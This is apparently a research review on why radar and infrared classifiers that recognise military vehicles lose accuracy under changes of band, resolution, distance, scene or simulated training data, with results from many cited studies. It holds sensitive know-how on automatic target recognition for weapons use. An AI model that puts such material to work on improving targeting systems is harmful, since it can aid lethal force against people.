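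The reason is that phase depends on distance measured in fractions of a wavelength. The phase difference between two points on a vehicle is 4πfd/c, from the formula above. Moving from 9.6 to 14.6 gigahertz changes it by a full turn for every 3 centimetres of d, so across a car several metres long, the phase patterns in the two bands have no simple relation. Polarisation can also change phase without changing magnitude. A metal corner with a level crease returns HH and VV echoes of equal strength but opposite phase, while a flat plate facing the radar returns them in phase. Liu and colleagues add that the magnitude images had extra processing to improve their visual quality, which may have made them more alike.

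The comparison does not isolate the effect of phase, however, because Liu and colleagues list pre-trained starting weights for seven of the eight magnitude networks but not for the eighth, HDANet, or for MS-CVNets or LDSF. HDANet lost 26 points when the polarisation changed, the most of any magnitude network, but only 9 or 10 when the band changed. A lack of pre-training might therefore explain part of the polarisation losses of MS-CVNets and LDSF, but probably not their band losses.

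LDSF's results are also in dispute. *SAR-GTR* (2025), which tests another method on the same settings, gives LDSF an accuracy of 92.6% under matched conditions, 84.2% from X to Ku, 77.1% from Ku to X and 72.9% on new polarisations. These losses of 8, 15 and 20 points are typical of magnitude networks. LDSF uses the complex image to estimate the position and type of each scattering centre, so its network does not have to process raw phase. MS-CVNets processes the complex pixels directly, and its scores are the same in both papers. The evidence that phase makes a classifier fragile is therefore strong only for MS-CVNets. More generally, *Magnitude Is All You Need?* (2026) reports that magnitude-only methods often match or beat those that use phase.

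### Why these losses are smaller than those from angle or scene

ConvNeXt scored 88.4% on a new band and 83.1% on new polarisations, but only 43.1% on new depression angles, 21.1% on new azimuths and 16.5% in new scenes. This is partly because a new angle exposes different corners of the vehicle and changes the shape of its shadow and layover, whereas a new band or polarisation leaves the vehicle's outline, shadow and scattering-centre positions largely unchanged.

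The test design probably explains some of it too. Because the radar recorded every view in all four polarisations, nearly every chip in the polarisation test shows a vehicle that the network trained on, in the same spot and from the same direction. The two bands also have almost equal numbers of images, from the same vehicles, sites and range of angles.

A network could therefore do well partly by recognising the place. It could use walls, kerbs and trees, which stay in place, but speckle would not help it across bands because the two frequency ranges, 9.0 to 10.2 and 14.0 to 15.2 gigahertz, do not overlap. Shaya did not repeat the background-only experiment for the band and polarisation tests, so the ground's contribution to the 88.4% and 83.1% results is unknown.

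The matched score has the same problem, because the random split puts at least one of the three companion polarisations in training for about 97% of SOC-40's test chips. Both scores are inflated, and the 13-point gap between them does not measure how well ConvNeXt would handle a new polarisation in a new place.

ATRNet-STAR contains the images needed for a stricter test. Its sandstone and factory scenes both include all 40 vehicle types in both bands. A researcher could train a network on X-band sandstone images, then test it on X-band and Ku-band factory images. The difference between the two scores would measure the accuracy lost to the band change when the network cannot rely on a background it saw in training.

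### A different radar in a different place

*SED-FOD* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors across three airborne image sets from Sandia National Laboratories. FARAD-X (X band) and FARAD-Ka (Ka band, 35.6 gigahertz) show a dense urban area at the University of New Mexico in 2015. MiniSAR (Ku band) shows a suburban scene at Kirtland Air Force Base in 2005. All three have a resolution of 0.1 metres. The detectors only had to find vehicles, not identify their type.

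A detector trained on FARAD-X scored an average precision of 22.5% on MiniSAR, and one trained on FARAD-Ka scored 25.8%. A detector trained on MiniSAR scored 19.4% on FARAD-X and 22.6% on FARAD-Ka. The MiniSAR images were not especially hard, since the method that Yang and colleagues propose reached 73.6% on them after training on FARAD-X and ten labelled MiniSAR images, and 75.4% with FARAD-Ka in place of FARAD-X.

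Going from FARAD-X to MiniSAR changes the band from X to Ku, as in one ATRNet-STAR test. In that test, the YOLOv8 detector's score fell only from 86.1% to 72.4%, although it also had to classify each vehicle as one of 40 types. The far worse result on MiniSAR suggests that the new site, the ten-year gap and other differences between the radars matter more than the band. The similar scores of the X-band and Ka-band detectors on MiniSAR also suggest this. The comparison with ATRNet-STAR is rough, because Yang and colleagues had only 247 training images from FARAD-X, and each test image could contain many vehicles instead of one.

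A few labelled images from the new radar can improve a detector considerably, but a single image can make it worse. Yang and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training an existing detector on new examples. With one FARAD-X image, the MiniSAR detector's score fell from 19.4% to 8.2%, and with three it rose to 42.9%.

### Coarser and finer images

Qin and colleagues tested how a change in resolution affects vehicle detection, using two sets of airborne Ka-band images, one at 0.1 metres and the other at 0.5 metres. They enlarged the coarse images so that vehicles were the same size in both sets. A Faster R-CNN detector trained on the fine images had an average precision of 27.1% on the coarse ones and found only about a third of the vehicles. One trained on the coarse images had an average precision of 44.9% on the fine ones.

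Losing detail thus seems to do more harm than gaining it, but tests on aircraft detection found the opposite. A detector trained on 3-metre images from the TerraSAR satellite scored 14.5% on 1-metre images from the Chinese satellite Gaofen-3, while one trained on the Gaofen-3 images scored 24.0% on the TerraSAR images. The two satellites also use different radar bands, so resolution is not the only cause.

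These scores should be compared with those of detectors trained and tested at the same resolution. The nearest substitute is Qin and colleagues' method, which also trains on unlabelled images at the new resolution. It scored 65.2% and 71.8% on vehicles and 56.3% and 52.4% on aircraft, which means that much of the shortfall comes from the resolution mismatch rather than the difficulty of the test images.

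### Between satellites, and from aircraft to satellite

In *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Unknown-Class Detection in Imbalanced SAR Ship Classification*, Awais, Reggiannini and colleagues (2026) tested the classification of cargo ships, tankers and fishing vessels across two satellites. They used Gaofen-3 images with a resolution of about 1.5 metres and images from the European satellite Sentinel-1 at about 20 metres. They kept six pre-trained networks unchanged and trained a small classifier on top of each. Their main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the per-class accuracies, for which chance is 33.3%.

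| Training images | Test images | Best balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gaofen-3 | Gaofen-3 | 73.4% |
| Sentinel-1 | Gaofen-3 | 33.3% |
| Sentinel-1 | Sentinel-1 | 53.2% |
| Gaofen-3 | Sentinel-1 | 45.6% |

Classifiers trained on Sentinel-1 images learned nothing that helped them classify ships in Gaofen-3 images. The best of them, built on a network called Prithvi, labelled 64.5% of the Gaofen-3 images correctly, but only because it labelled almost every ship "cargo" and cargo ships make up 64.5% of those images.

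The loss is less clear for networks trained on Gaofen-3 images and tested on Sentinel-1 images. Three of the six had slightly or clearly higher balanced accuracy than when they were trained on Sentinel-1 itself. This is probably because their scores after Sentinel-1 training were only 36% to 44%, as 73% of the Sentinel-1 ships are cargo ships and the classifiers favoured that class. Tankers make up 30% of the Gaofen-3 ships but 2% of the Sentinel-1 ships, so some of the loss may come from the different mix of ships rather than the change of radar.

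Moving a vehicle library from aircraft to satellites would change the viewing angle as well as the resolution. *Weakly-supervised land classification for coastal zone based on deep convolutional neural networks* (2020) gives the usual range for satellites as 20° to 45° from the vertical. This corresponds to depression angles of roughly 45° to 70°, far steeper than those of most MSTAR images. The paper, which is about land cover, advises against mixing airborne and satellite images in one training set.

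Liu and colleagues did not test the effect of platform resolution because of the cost. However, they collected a small number of satellite images of the same vehicles and scenes while the drone was flying, and plan to use them in a future version of ATRNet-STAR.

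## How do classifiers of visible-light and infrared images degrade?

A vehicle covers fewer pixels the farther it is from the camera, and its brightness in an infrared image also depends on its temperature. Both effects reduce accuracy, but the largest published losses seem to occur mainly because classifiers learn to rely on background clues that are missing from new footage, as radar classifiers also do.

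Most of the evidence comes from detectors, which locate and classify vehicles in a whole frame in one step. Their usual score is mean average precision (mAP), which is the average precision used for radar detectors, averaged over the vehicle types.

### The DSIAC videos

The usual public test for infrared target recognition is a set of videos that the US Army's Night Vision and Electronic Sensors Directorate recorded in 2006. DSIAC, a US Department of Defense information centre, distributes them with weather records and the calculated temperature difference between each target and its background.

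*Long-Range Thermal Target Detection in Data-Limited Settings Using Restricted Receptive Fields* (Poster, Hu and Nasrabadi, 2023) describes how the recording was made. A visible-light camera and a mid-wave infrared camera (3 to 5 micrometres) overlooked a valley of dry scrubland. Each target travelled alone around a circle 100 metres across while the cameras filmed for a minute. The crews repeated this at distances from 1 to 5 kilometres, in steps of 500 metres. Both cameras filmed by day, and the infrared camera also filmed at night.

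The set has ten vehicles, counting the D20 towed gun. Five of them (the T-72, BMP-2, BTR-70, BRDM-2 and ZSU-23-4) are also in MSTAR. The other four are a 2S3 self-propelled gun, an MT-LB carrier, a pickup truck and a sport utility vehicle.

The videos show unobstructed vehicles in favourable conditions, and *Improving Object Detection by Modifying Synthetic Data with Explainable AI* (2024) criticises their lack of varied scenes. They also show only moving targets, so a classifier trained on them has no examples of parked vehicles with cold engines. According to *Infrared Imagery Datasets* (Knight, 2020), a US military data centre at Eglin Air Force Base holds recordings of cold and running vehicles at different times of day and under different amounts of sun, but much of this material is classified.

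### How heat, time of day and distance change the image

Every object emits infrared radiation, and a warmer one emits more. *Optimising observing strategies for monitoring animals using drone-mounted thermal infrared cameras* (2018) gives the formula

L = AσT⁴

where L is the radiated power, A the object's surface area, T its temperature in kelvins and σ a constant. If materials are alike, a vehicle at 27°C emits about 15% more per square metre than ground at 17°C, but only about 1% more than ground at 26°C. The formula adds up all wavelengths. At 4 micrometres, in the middle of the DSIAC camera's band, the differences are about 50% and 4%. A vehicle that stands out clearly in the morning can therefore almost disappear once the sun has warmed the ground, which engineers call thermal crossover.

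The vehicle's heat pattern changes too. In *RGB-to-IR image translation for infrared vehicle detection in unseen UAV domains*, Eker, Fokkinga and colleagues (2026) list engine heat, thermal reflections, heat retained by different materials and earlier weather among the causes. The same tank can have a bright engine deck after a drive and a nearly uniform hull after a cold night.

Several studies show the effect of crossover on other targets. In *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?* (2026), crossover affected more than half of the labelled drones and was associated with a substantial drop in mAP. *Assessing thermal imagery integration into object detection methods* (2022) reports that infrared-only detectors performed poorly at noon in tests over a Virginia highway, probably because the camera had low resolution and the warm asphalt hid the cars. The asphalt was still warm just after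 sunset.

Accuracy also varies with the season. *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (2025) reports that landmine detectors combining colour and infrared drone images had a mean mAP of 50.8% on January afternoons and 29.3% at noon in May. Mines produce no heat of their own, so the difference probably comes from sun, soil and plants.

The DSIAC videos show vehicles both by day and at night. *YOLOatr* (Safdar, Akram and colleagues, 2025) lists results at 5 kilometres for a detector that Chen and colleagues published in 2021, which scored 99.5% at night and 85.5% by day. Chen and colleagues attribute the better night results to the greater contrast between the vehicle's heat and the background's. Both scores come from footage resembling the training footage, so they show that daytime images are harder but don't measure how a detector trained at night performs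 by day. The DSIAC set could also be used for that test, because it shows the same vehicles in the same valley at the same distances in both conditions.

In tests on artificially compressed DSIAC videos, Kwan, Chou and colleagues (*Deep Learning-Based Target Tracking and Classification for Low Quality Videos*, 2019) got better results from visible images than from infrared by day, and they recommend infrared at night. They also note that shadows can mislead a detector in visible images, and that smoke, dust and fog scatter visible light more than mid-wave infrared.

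Distance mainly reduces detail. The average DSIAC vehicle covers 61 by 24 pixels at 1 kilometre and 12 by 4 at 5 kilometres, about a twenty-seventh of the area. Image processing can also make classification harder. For example, Poster and colleagues stretch the brightness of each frame so that its darkest pixel becomes black and its brightest white. A hot object elsewhere in the frame therefore makes the vehicle look dimmer.

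### Near-perfect scores on familiar videos

Early neural-network results on the DSIAC videos were very good. Mahalanobis and McIntosh (2019), in *A comparison of target detection algorithms*, tested the Faster R-CNN detector against an older method based on correlation filters. On a test set of only the smallest and faintest quarter of the targets, Faster R-CNN found 80% of the vehicles with 0.01 false alarms per square degree of view. The older method found 45% with 40 times as many false alarms.

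Their training set contained every hundredth frame from all distances, and their test frames also came from all distances, so each test frame was within about 1.7 seconds of a training frame from the same video. Later studies often sampled more densely. If a researcher keeps every tenth frame and splits them at random into training and test sets, neighbouring frames are a third of a second apart. In that time, a vehicle driving at 10 miles per hour moves 1.5 metres and turns by less than 2°.

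In *Contrastive Learning and Cycle Consistency-based Transductive Transfer Learning for Target Annotation*, Sami, Hasan and colleagues (2024) divided the frames at random in this way and trained a classifier on infrared chips of all ten vehicles. Its accuracy was 99.5% at 1 kilometre and 93.6% at 5 kilometres. Poster and colleagues doubt that such figures are good evidence of recognition, because a person can barely see the target at the longest distances.

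Arif and Mahalanobis (2020), in *Multiple View Generation and Classification of Mid-Wave Infrared Images Using Deep Learning*, studied missing views rather than missing distances. They trained a network to predict how a vehicle would look from another side, then replaced all the BRDM-2's training images with predicted ones. Accuracy on eight vehicle types was 68%, compared with 79% when all the training images were real. The vehicles were no more than 1 kilometre away, so the experiment did not test longer distances.

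### Testing at new distances

Researchers now distinguish two kinds of test on the DSIAC videos. In a correlated test, the test frames come from the same distances as the training frames, and in practice from the same videos. In a decorrelated test, the test frames come from distances not in the training set.

Safdar and colleagues ran both tests with four vehicles, by day and night. They compared YOLOv5s, a small, fast detector, with YOLOatr, their modified version, which has an extra output for very small objects and trains on a different mix of altered images. They trained both detectors on images taken at 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 kilometres.

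| Detector | Correlated test (1 to 2.5 km) | Decorrelated test (3 km) |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s | 99.4% | 26.3% |
| YOLOatr | 99.6% | 37.7% |

YOLOatr scored 62.2% on the T-72 at 3 kilometres but only 16.3% on the pickup truck. Safdar and colleagues suggest that the tank is easier because it is larger and gives off more heat.

They suggest that the overall fall was probably due to smaller targets, lost detail and changed clutter. Size alone is unlikely to explain it, because a vehicle at 3 kilometres looks only about 17% smaller than at 2.5 kilometres, and YOLOatr's training already included images randomly enlarged or shrunk by up to 30%. However, the scene did change, since the camera's view of the valley at 3 kilometres differs from its views at 2 and 2.5 kilometres, according to Poster and colleagues.

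The same paper also reports 85.5% for YOLOatr in a test that looks harder, with training at 1 to 2 kilometres and testing at 2.5 to 3.5. That figure is hard to reconcile with the 37.7%. It appears beside a result by McIntosh and colleagues, and Safdar and colleagues say elsewhere that this work dealt only with detecting vehicles. If the 85.5% also measures only detection, then most of the loss at new distances comes from classification.

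Poster and colleagues better separated the effects of target size and scene. They trained detectors on eight vehicles at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 kilometres and tested them at the distances in between, so the detectors had seen every target both larger and smaller than it appeared in testing. The last column shows results for a network they designed for small targets.

| Distance | In the training set? | Average target, pixels | YOLOv5s | Network by Poster and colleagues |
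|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km | yes | 61 × 24 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.5 km | no | 40 × 16 | 96.6% | 99.5% |
| 2 km | yes | 30 × 12 | 100% | 100% |
| 2.5 km | no | 23 × 10 | 44.8% | 67.2% |
| 3 km | yes | 19 × 8 | 99.9% | 99.7% |
| 3.5 km | no | 17 × 6 | 77.2% | 84.4% |
| 4 km | yes | 14 × 6 | 93.3% | 95.2% |
| 4.5 km | no | 13 × 5 | 19.4% | 27.3% |
| 5 km | yes | 12 × 4 | 75.7% | 87.4% |

Both networks scored about 60 points lower at 4.5 kilometres than at 5, although the targets appear slightly larger at 4.5 kilometres. Their scores at 5 kilometres must therefore depend largely on features they learned from the particular videos. Each vehicle drove alone, so the pattern of warm and cool ground in a video could identify the vehicle, much as the grass does in MSTAR.

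The dip at 2.5 kilometres also suggests that the background affects accuracy. The camera's view is the same from 3 to 4.5 kilometres, so when a detector trains at 3 and 4 kilometres, its training images include the scene it is tested on at 3.5. The view at 2.5 kilometres appears at no other distance. The background does not explain every difference, since scores are lowest at 4.5 kilometres, where the view is familiar but the targets are so small that little of the vehicle remains to recognise.

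To test the idea directly, Poster and colleagues copied a vehicle that YOLOv5s had detected and pasted it elsewhere in the same frame. YOLOv5s missed most of the copies until they included a 100-by-100-pixel patch of the original surroundings. Pasting leaves seams, as it does in radar images, but a network limited to a 49-by-49-pixel area for each decision found nearly all the copies despite the same seams.

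Limiting the image area that a network can use helped at most of the new distances, but the best size varied. An area 105 pixels wide gave the highest score at 2.5 kilometres, and one 41 pixels wide gave the highest at 4.5 kilometres. The final design combines the two. Networks with different areas also differ in depth, which may have contributed to the improvement.

Detectors can use movement in video, which a single frame lacks. Safdar and colleagues list results that Cuellar and Mahalanobis published in 2021 for detectors trained at 4 and 4.5 kilometres and tested at 5, where they only had to find the vehicle. An older YOLO detector scored 3.5% with single frames and 20.7% with several frames at once, while a network designed for moving targets reached 95%. Methods that rely on movement need a steady background, which Safdar and colleagues say is often missing in real operations. These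 methods would also miss a parked vehicle.

### From visible images to infrared

Labelled photographs are far more common than labelled infrared images, so one shortcut is to train a model on photographs and apply it to infrared images. *Meta-UDA* (VS, Poster and colleagues, 2021) measured how well this works with Faster R-CNN on eight DSIAC vehicles.

Researchers have also tried unsupervised adaptation, which adds unlabeled infrared images to the training. A second network is trained to classify images as visible or infrared from the detector's internal features, while the detector learns features that make this classification fail. DA Faster R-CNN is an existing method of this type. Meta-UDA strengthens the second network and repeatedly adjusts the detector's starting values based on how well the adaptation is working.

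| Detector | Infrared at 1 km | Infrared at 5 km | All five distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on visible images only | 32.2% | 0.0% | 5.2% |
| Adapted with DA Faster R-CNN | 36.1% | 0.0% | 6.2% |
| Adapted with Meta-UDA | 41.9% | 1.1% | 9.1% |
| "Oracle" | 100% | 26.1% | 71.4% |

The oracle is presumably a detector trained on labelled infrared images, though the paper describes it inconsistently. The oracle's training and test frames came from the same videos, which inflates its scores, so the gap between 71.4% and 5.2% overstates how much performance drops from visible to infrared, but the drop is still very large. Even at 1 kilometre, where the vehicles are big and clear, the unadapted detector scored 81.6% on the BTR-70 but only 6.0% on the ZSU-23-4.

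Adaptation worked much better in the opposite direction, from infrared to visible. Sami and colleagues trained a system on labelled infrared chips and unlabelled visible ones. It learns to turn an infrared chip into an imitation visible one and back again, and trains a classifier for visible chips in the process. The classifier labelled 76.6% of the visible chips correctly, against 99.3% for one trained on labelled visible chips. *Deep Transductive Transfer Learning for Automatic Target Recognition* (Sami, Nasrabadi and Rao, 2023) describes an earlier version that reached 71.6%.

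The 76.6% and Meta-UDA's 9.1% are not comparable because Sami and colleagues classified chips that were already cut out and scaled to a common size. Their system did not have to find the vehicle or handle changes in its size. They also do not report the accuracy of an infrared classifier applied to visible chips without adaptation, so how much adaptation improved accuracy is unknown.

Labelling 1% of the visible training chips raised the accuracy to 88.5%, and labelling 10% raised it to 97.1%. But because the split was random, 1% amounts to roughly ten labelled frames from every video, which a unit photographing an unfamiliar vehicle in a new place would not have.

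Sami and colleagues repeated the experiment on two other image sets. From mid-wave to long-wave infrared, the adapted classifier got 80.0% of vehicles right, compared with 93.7% for one trained on labelled long-wave images. For ships, from visible to infrared, the figures were 55.4% and 86.0%. The smaller gap between the two infrared bands makes sense because both record heat, but the vehicle set has only 572 chips, and one error in its test set changes the accuracy by about one percentage point.

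### New places and cameras, seen from drones

Eker and colleagues trained infrared detectors to find vehicles of any type in three collections of drone images, then tested them on two others. The mean average precision (mAP) was 50.8% on Kust4K, whose viewpoint resembles that of the training images, but 25.6% on VTUAV. The VTUAV images were recorded from only 5 to 20 metres up, while the training drones mostly flew at 80 to 120 metres, so the vehicles in VTUAV look larger and appear from a different angle.

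The training images also vary less than one would expect from three collections, because one collection supplies 95% of the 24,704 images. All five collections use long-wave infrared and sensors with the same number of pixels, so the losses cannot come from a change of band.

Eker and colleagues then used an image-generating model to turn colour photographs from the new collections into synthetic infrared images, which they added to the training set. The mAP rose to 60.1% on Kust4K and 38.4% on VTUAV. Detectors trained on real infrared images from the new collections did better still. The method needs labelled colour photographs of the new area, which are easier to get than infrared ones but still take work to collect and label. It also still has the problem that a colour photograph does not show which engines are warm.

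*Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026) tested whether detectors trained on public civilian images would work on military ones. The test set comes from a European defence project and is not public, so none of the detectors can have trained on it. Its 3,316 frames show people and civilian and military vehicles, including T-62 and T-72 tanks. Trees and rain hide some of the targets. The drone images were taken at a site in France in mild, partly rainy weather, and the ground-level images at a snowy site in Norway.

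The detectors only had to label objects as people or vehicles. The best of eight types, RT-DETR, reached an average precision of nearly 30% on both drone and ground-level images. Further training on VisDrone, a set of drone photographs of Chinese cities, improved the detectors' results on the drone images but worsened them on the ground-level images. Liezenga and colleagues conclude that training on images from the intended setting is still crucial.

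The experiment does not show how much of the shortfall comes from the change of setting, because no detector was trained on the military images, and small and partly hidden targets would be hard for any detector. The results also cannot separate the effect of viewpoint from that of weather, since all the drone images come from one country and all the ground-level images from the other.

### Which causes radar and camera classifiers share

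Image classifiers, like radar classifiers, learn the background. Random splits hide this because they put near-copies in both the training and test sets. In video the near-copies are neighbouring frames, and in the radar dataset ATRNet-STAR they are images of the same scene in different polarisations.

Radar and infrared losses are easiest to compare for detectors that only have to find vehicles after a change of both place and sensor. The radar detectors of Yang and colleagues scored 19% to 26%, and the infrared detectors of Eker and colleagues scored 26% to 51%. These scores do not show that infrared is more robust, because the infrared detectors had about 100 times as many training images as the radar detector trained on FARAD-X, and the two papers may require different amounts of overlap to count a detection as correct.

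Camera images get coarser with distance, so a single camera produces large and small images of the same vehicle in one day. The resolution of a SAR image does not depend on distance in this way, and SAR images lose detail mainly when the radar or its settings change.

Heat affects only infrared images, and daylight affects mainly visible-light ones. Radar avoids both problems but has its own, such as scattering centres that vanish when the viewing angle changes by a few degrees, so cameras may tolerate small changes of angle better than radars. These camera tests cannot confirm this, because the DSIAC images show the vehicles from all sides but at nearly the same height, and the drone tests change the location as well as the angle.

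The change from visible light to infrared is also specific to cameras. It reduced accuracy far more than the radar change from X band to Ku band, where both images record the same kind of echo.

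## How well do classifiers trained on simulated radar images recognise real vehicles?

Many radar classifiers fail in conditions for which nobody collected images, such as a truck seen from a steep angle or a tank parked among trees. Simulation could in principle fill these gaps, because software can calculate what a radar would record from a 3D model of a vehicle at any angle. Networks trained only on simulated images have scored from 20% to 97% on real images of ten vehicle types. Much of that spread comes from differences in how closely the 3D models matched the test vehicles.

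### How software computes a radar image

Measuring a vehicle means flying a radar past it, which is expensive, and an air force may have no access to a foreign tank. *The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset*, which describes a US Air Force image set, suggests that this expense explains why researchers still relied on the MSTAR dataset when it was over 20 years old. A simulation needs only a 3D model of the vehicle, which researchers can build from drawings, photographs or video clips, according to *Soft Segmented Randomization* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2024).

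The surface of the 3D model consists of many small flat facets, and an engineer gives each one a material that determines how strongly it reflects and how rough it is. The software then calculates where the radar's energy goes. Solving the full wave equations for a whole vehicle takes too long when a classifier needs thousands of images, so most simulators use approximations that work when the wavelength is much shorter than the vehicle.

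In ray tracing, the software fires a dense grid of rays at the model from the radar's direction. Each ray bounces from facet to facet like light off mirrors, and at the last facet the software calculates the wave that returns to the radar. It then adds up the returns:

E = a₁ · exp(−2πi · R₁/λ) + a₂ · exp(−2πi · R₂/λ) + …

Here a is the strength of each return, R the length of its path out and back, and λ the wavelength. The exponential gives the phase, which makes the result very sensitive to shape. At MSTAR's wavelength of 3.1 centimetres, moving a surface 0.8 centimetres towards the radar shortens the path by about half a wavelength, so an echo that reinforced its neighbour now cancels it.

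A simulator can calculate every pulse the radar sends along its flight path and combine the echoes into an image, but it is much quicker to calculate the echoes from one point in the middle of the path and place them directly on the image grid. This gives a "source image", in which each reflector is a perfectly sharp point. The software then blurs the source image to the real radar's resolution and adds the radar's thermal noise.

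*Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (Camus, Houssay and colleagues, 2025) describes two simulators from the French company Scalian DS that work this way. MOCEM, which the company has developed for the French defence ministry for more than 20 years, searches the 3D model for the shapes that dominate radar echoes, such as flat plates and corners, and calculates each echo from a formula. Salsa, which is newer, traces rays instead of searching for particular shapes.

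### Where the simulation departs from reality

SAMPLE's creators list several simplifications in their simulations. The simulated ground is flat and empty, with the same statistical roughness everywhere, whereas real ground has slopes, rocks, plants and different soils. The wave physics is approximate, and the 3D models lack the dents, dirt and manufacturing differences of real vehicles.

The single-viewpoint shortcut introduces errors because it ignores how some corners gradually pass into shadow and phases drift over a real flight path. Kim and colleagues compared SAMPLE's simulated and measured images and found that the simulated ground had weaker speckle and a different average brightness. Some of the vehicles' bright points were also in different places.

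The resulting simulated-to-measured gap is a distribution shift like the others in this field, except that it affects every training image.

### SAMPLE and the 95% result

The Air Force Research Laboratory released SAMPLE (Synthetic and Measured Paired Labeled Experiment) in 2019. Its public part contains 1,345 measured images, each paired with a simulated image of the same vehicle from the same angle. Five of its ten classes are also in the standard MSTAR test: the 2S1, BMP-2, BTR-70, T-72 and ZSU-23-4. The other five are the American M1 and M60 tanks, M2 infantry fighting vehicle, M35 truck and M548 carrier. The measured images come from the MSTAR flights, at depression angles of 14° to 17° and azimuths of 10° to 80°.

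The makers of the simulated images tried to remove every difference from the measured images that they could control, so that researchers could study the differences that remained. They corrected errors in 3D models from the MSTAR programme and used photographs and notes from the flights to put hatches, doors and turrets in the right positions. They checked parts as small as 3 centimetres because that is about the radar's wavelength. A network trained on the simulated images still did far worse on measured images than a network trained on measured images.

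In the usual test, a network trains on the 806 simulated images at 14° to 16° and classifies the 539 measured images at 17°. ResNet18, a common image network, scores 63.84% without special training. The best single-network method in *Bridging a Gap in SAR-ATR* (Inkawhich, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021) reached 91.09%. It added random noise to the training images, switched off random parts of the network during training (dropout), and set the target probability for each correct label slightly below 100% (label smoothing). Combining several networks, still trained only on simulated images, raised accuracy above 95%.

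### The same recipes with ordinary 3D models

Few users of such a system would know the hatch positions on enemy tanks. Camus, Le Barbu and Monteux (2022), in *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models*, therefore repeated the experiment with 3D models that anyone can download. They used one model for each of MSTAR's ten classes and gave the surfaces generic materials. MOCEM then simulated every half degree of azimuth at depression angles of 16°, 17° and 18°, producing 21,600 images. They still matched the radar's resolution and noise, since users would know these for their own radar. They tested on the standard MSTAR images at 15°, in the version with three BMP-2s and three T-72s.

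The models differed from the real vehicles in many ways. The D7 bulldozer was 25 centimetres too wide and 30 too long, and its blade was in the wrong position. The ZIL-131 truck was 40 centimetres too long and had no front winch. The turrets of the T-72 and the ZSU-23-4 pointed in the wrong direction, and a log on the back of the ZSU-23-4 had the radar properties of metal.

Camus and colleagues trained ResNet18 with ten recipes from the SAMPLE study, 50 times each, and averaged the results. The table shows five of the ten. Adversarial training alters each training image to make it harder for the network to classify.

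| Training recipe | SAMPLE, original result | MOCEM images, tested on MSTAR | Same, with randomly shifted training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 63.84% | 23.52% | 43.06% |
| Noise and dropout | 88.28% | 21.00% | 30.01% |
| Noise, dropout and label smoothing | 91.09% | 20.34% | 31.42% |
| Adversarial training | 76.78% | 27.20% | 54.48% |
| Adversarial training, noise and dropout | 89.50% | 21.87% | 36.94% |

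The accuracy of the best single-network recipe fell from 91.09% to 20.34%, barely above the roughly 18% that a classifier would score on this test set by answering "BMP-2" every time.

The recipes also ranked differently on SAMPLE and the MOCEM images. Noise and dropout raised the plain network's score by 24 points on SAMPLE but lowered it by about 3 points on the MOCEM images, or by 13 when the training images were shifted. A developer who picked a recipe using SAMPLE would have chosen one of the worst for ordinary 3D models.

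Training converged as it should with every recipe, and Camus and colleagues point out that the poor results could not be detected at that stage. A developer with no measured images would have had no reason to adjust anything. Testing on more simulated images would not necessarily have revealed the problem either. In *IRASNet*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on simulated SAMPLE images. Both scored 99.9% on simulated images, but they scored 93.8% and 91.3% on measured ones. SAMPLE's simulated images come from exact 3D models, and the gap between simulated and measured scores could be much wider with poorer models.

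### What made SAMPLE easier

Camus and colleagues considered two possible explanations, that the recipes worked only under SAMPLE's favourable conditions or that MOCEM's images were too crude to train on. To test the first possibility, they kept SAMPLE's simulated images for training and changed only the measured test images.

In the SAMPLE dataset, each measured image has been shifted so that the vehicle sits exactly where it does in the matching simulated image. This can't be done in the field, because choosing the matching image requires knowing what the vehicle is. Camus and colleagues used the original, unshifted images and added images of the other BMP-2s and T-72s in MSTAR, vehicles that SAMPLE's 3D models do not match exactly.

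These two changes cut the accuracy of the previously best recipe from 91.09% to 47.87%. The highest score of any recipe after the changes was 49.22%, or 66.06% with randomly shifted training images. SAMPLE's simulations had not changed, so MOCEM cannot have caused this drop.

Camus and colleagues did not report the effects of the two changes separately, but a rough calculation shows that misalignment caused much of the loss in accuracy. Four extra vehicles add about 200 images to SAMPLE's 539. If the network had mislabelled all of those and kept its 91% accuracy on the rest, it would still have scored about 66%. Misalignment matters less when the training and test images are both measured. In Belloni and colleagues' experiment, leaving out shifted copies of the training images lowered a network's accuracy by less than 3 points.

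SAMPLE's narrow range of azimuths is a third advantage. It leaves out the views from directly in front, behind and to the side, where a flat surface can face the radar squarely and return one strong flash. Camus and colleagues suspect these are the hardest views. The altered SAMPLE test kept the narrow range but the MSTAR test did not, which may partly explain why the recipes did even worse on MSTAR.

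Lewis, Ashby and Zelnio, in *SAMPLE with a side of MSTAR*, have since extended SAMPLE with the rest of the public MSTAR images. Their new experiments test more than accuracy, because they want classifiers that can also handle vehicles outside the library.

### Varying what nobody can know in advance

In the same 2022 paper, Camus and colleagues proposed a method that combines two techniques. One of them, domain randomisation, comes from training robots in simulation. It varies the simulation's settings at random, over a range wide enough that real conditions should fall inside it. Each time the network trained on an image, the software gave that image a new resolution (between about 0.2 and 0.35 metres), ground brightness, noise level and vehicle position. Ground brightness varied over 15 decibels, about a 32-fold difference in power. The software also deleted half of the vehicle's brightest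 points at random, so that the network could not depend on any one of them.

Adversarial training changes each image in the way that most confuses the network. Formally, it looks for network weights w that minimise the average over the training images of

max L(w, x + δ, y), taken over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

where x is the image, y its true class, L the network's error and ε a limit on the size of the change. The network has to give the right answer for every image close to x, including the worst one. Finding the exact worst case is slow, so Camus and colleagues took a single step in the direction that raises the error fastest. They found that this gave better results than the 50 smaller steps of the SAMPLE study.

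They measured the contribution of each part by adding them one at a time.

| Training method | Accuracy on MSTAR |
|---|---|
| ResNet18, centred images | 23.52% |
| + random shifts | 43.06% |
| + other domain randomisation | 50.48% |
| + adversarial training | 66.70% |
| + larger network (DenseNet121) | 73.36% |
| + average of several networks | 74.24% |
| + average over 20 shifted copies of each test image | 75.34% |

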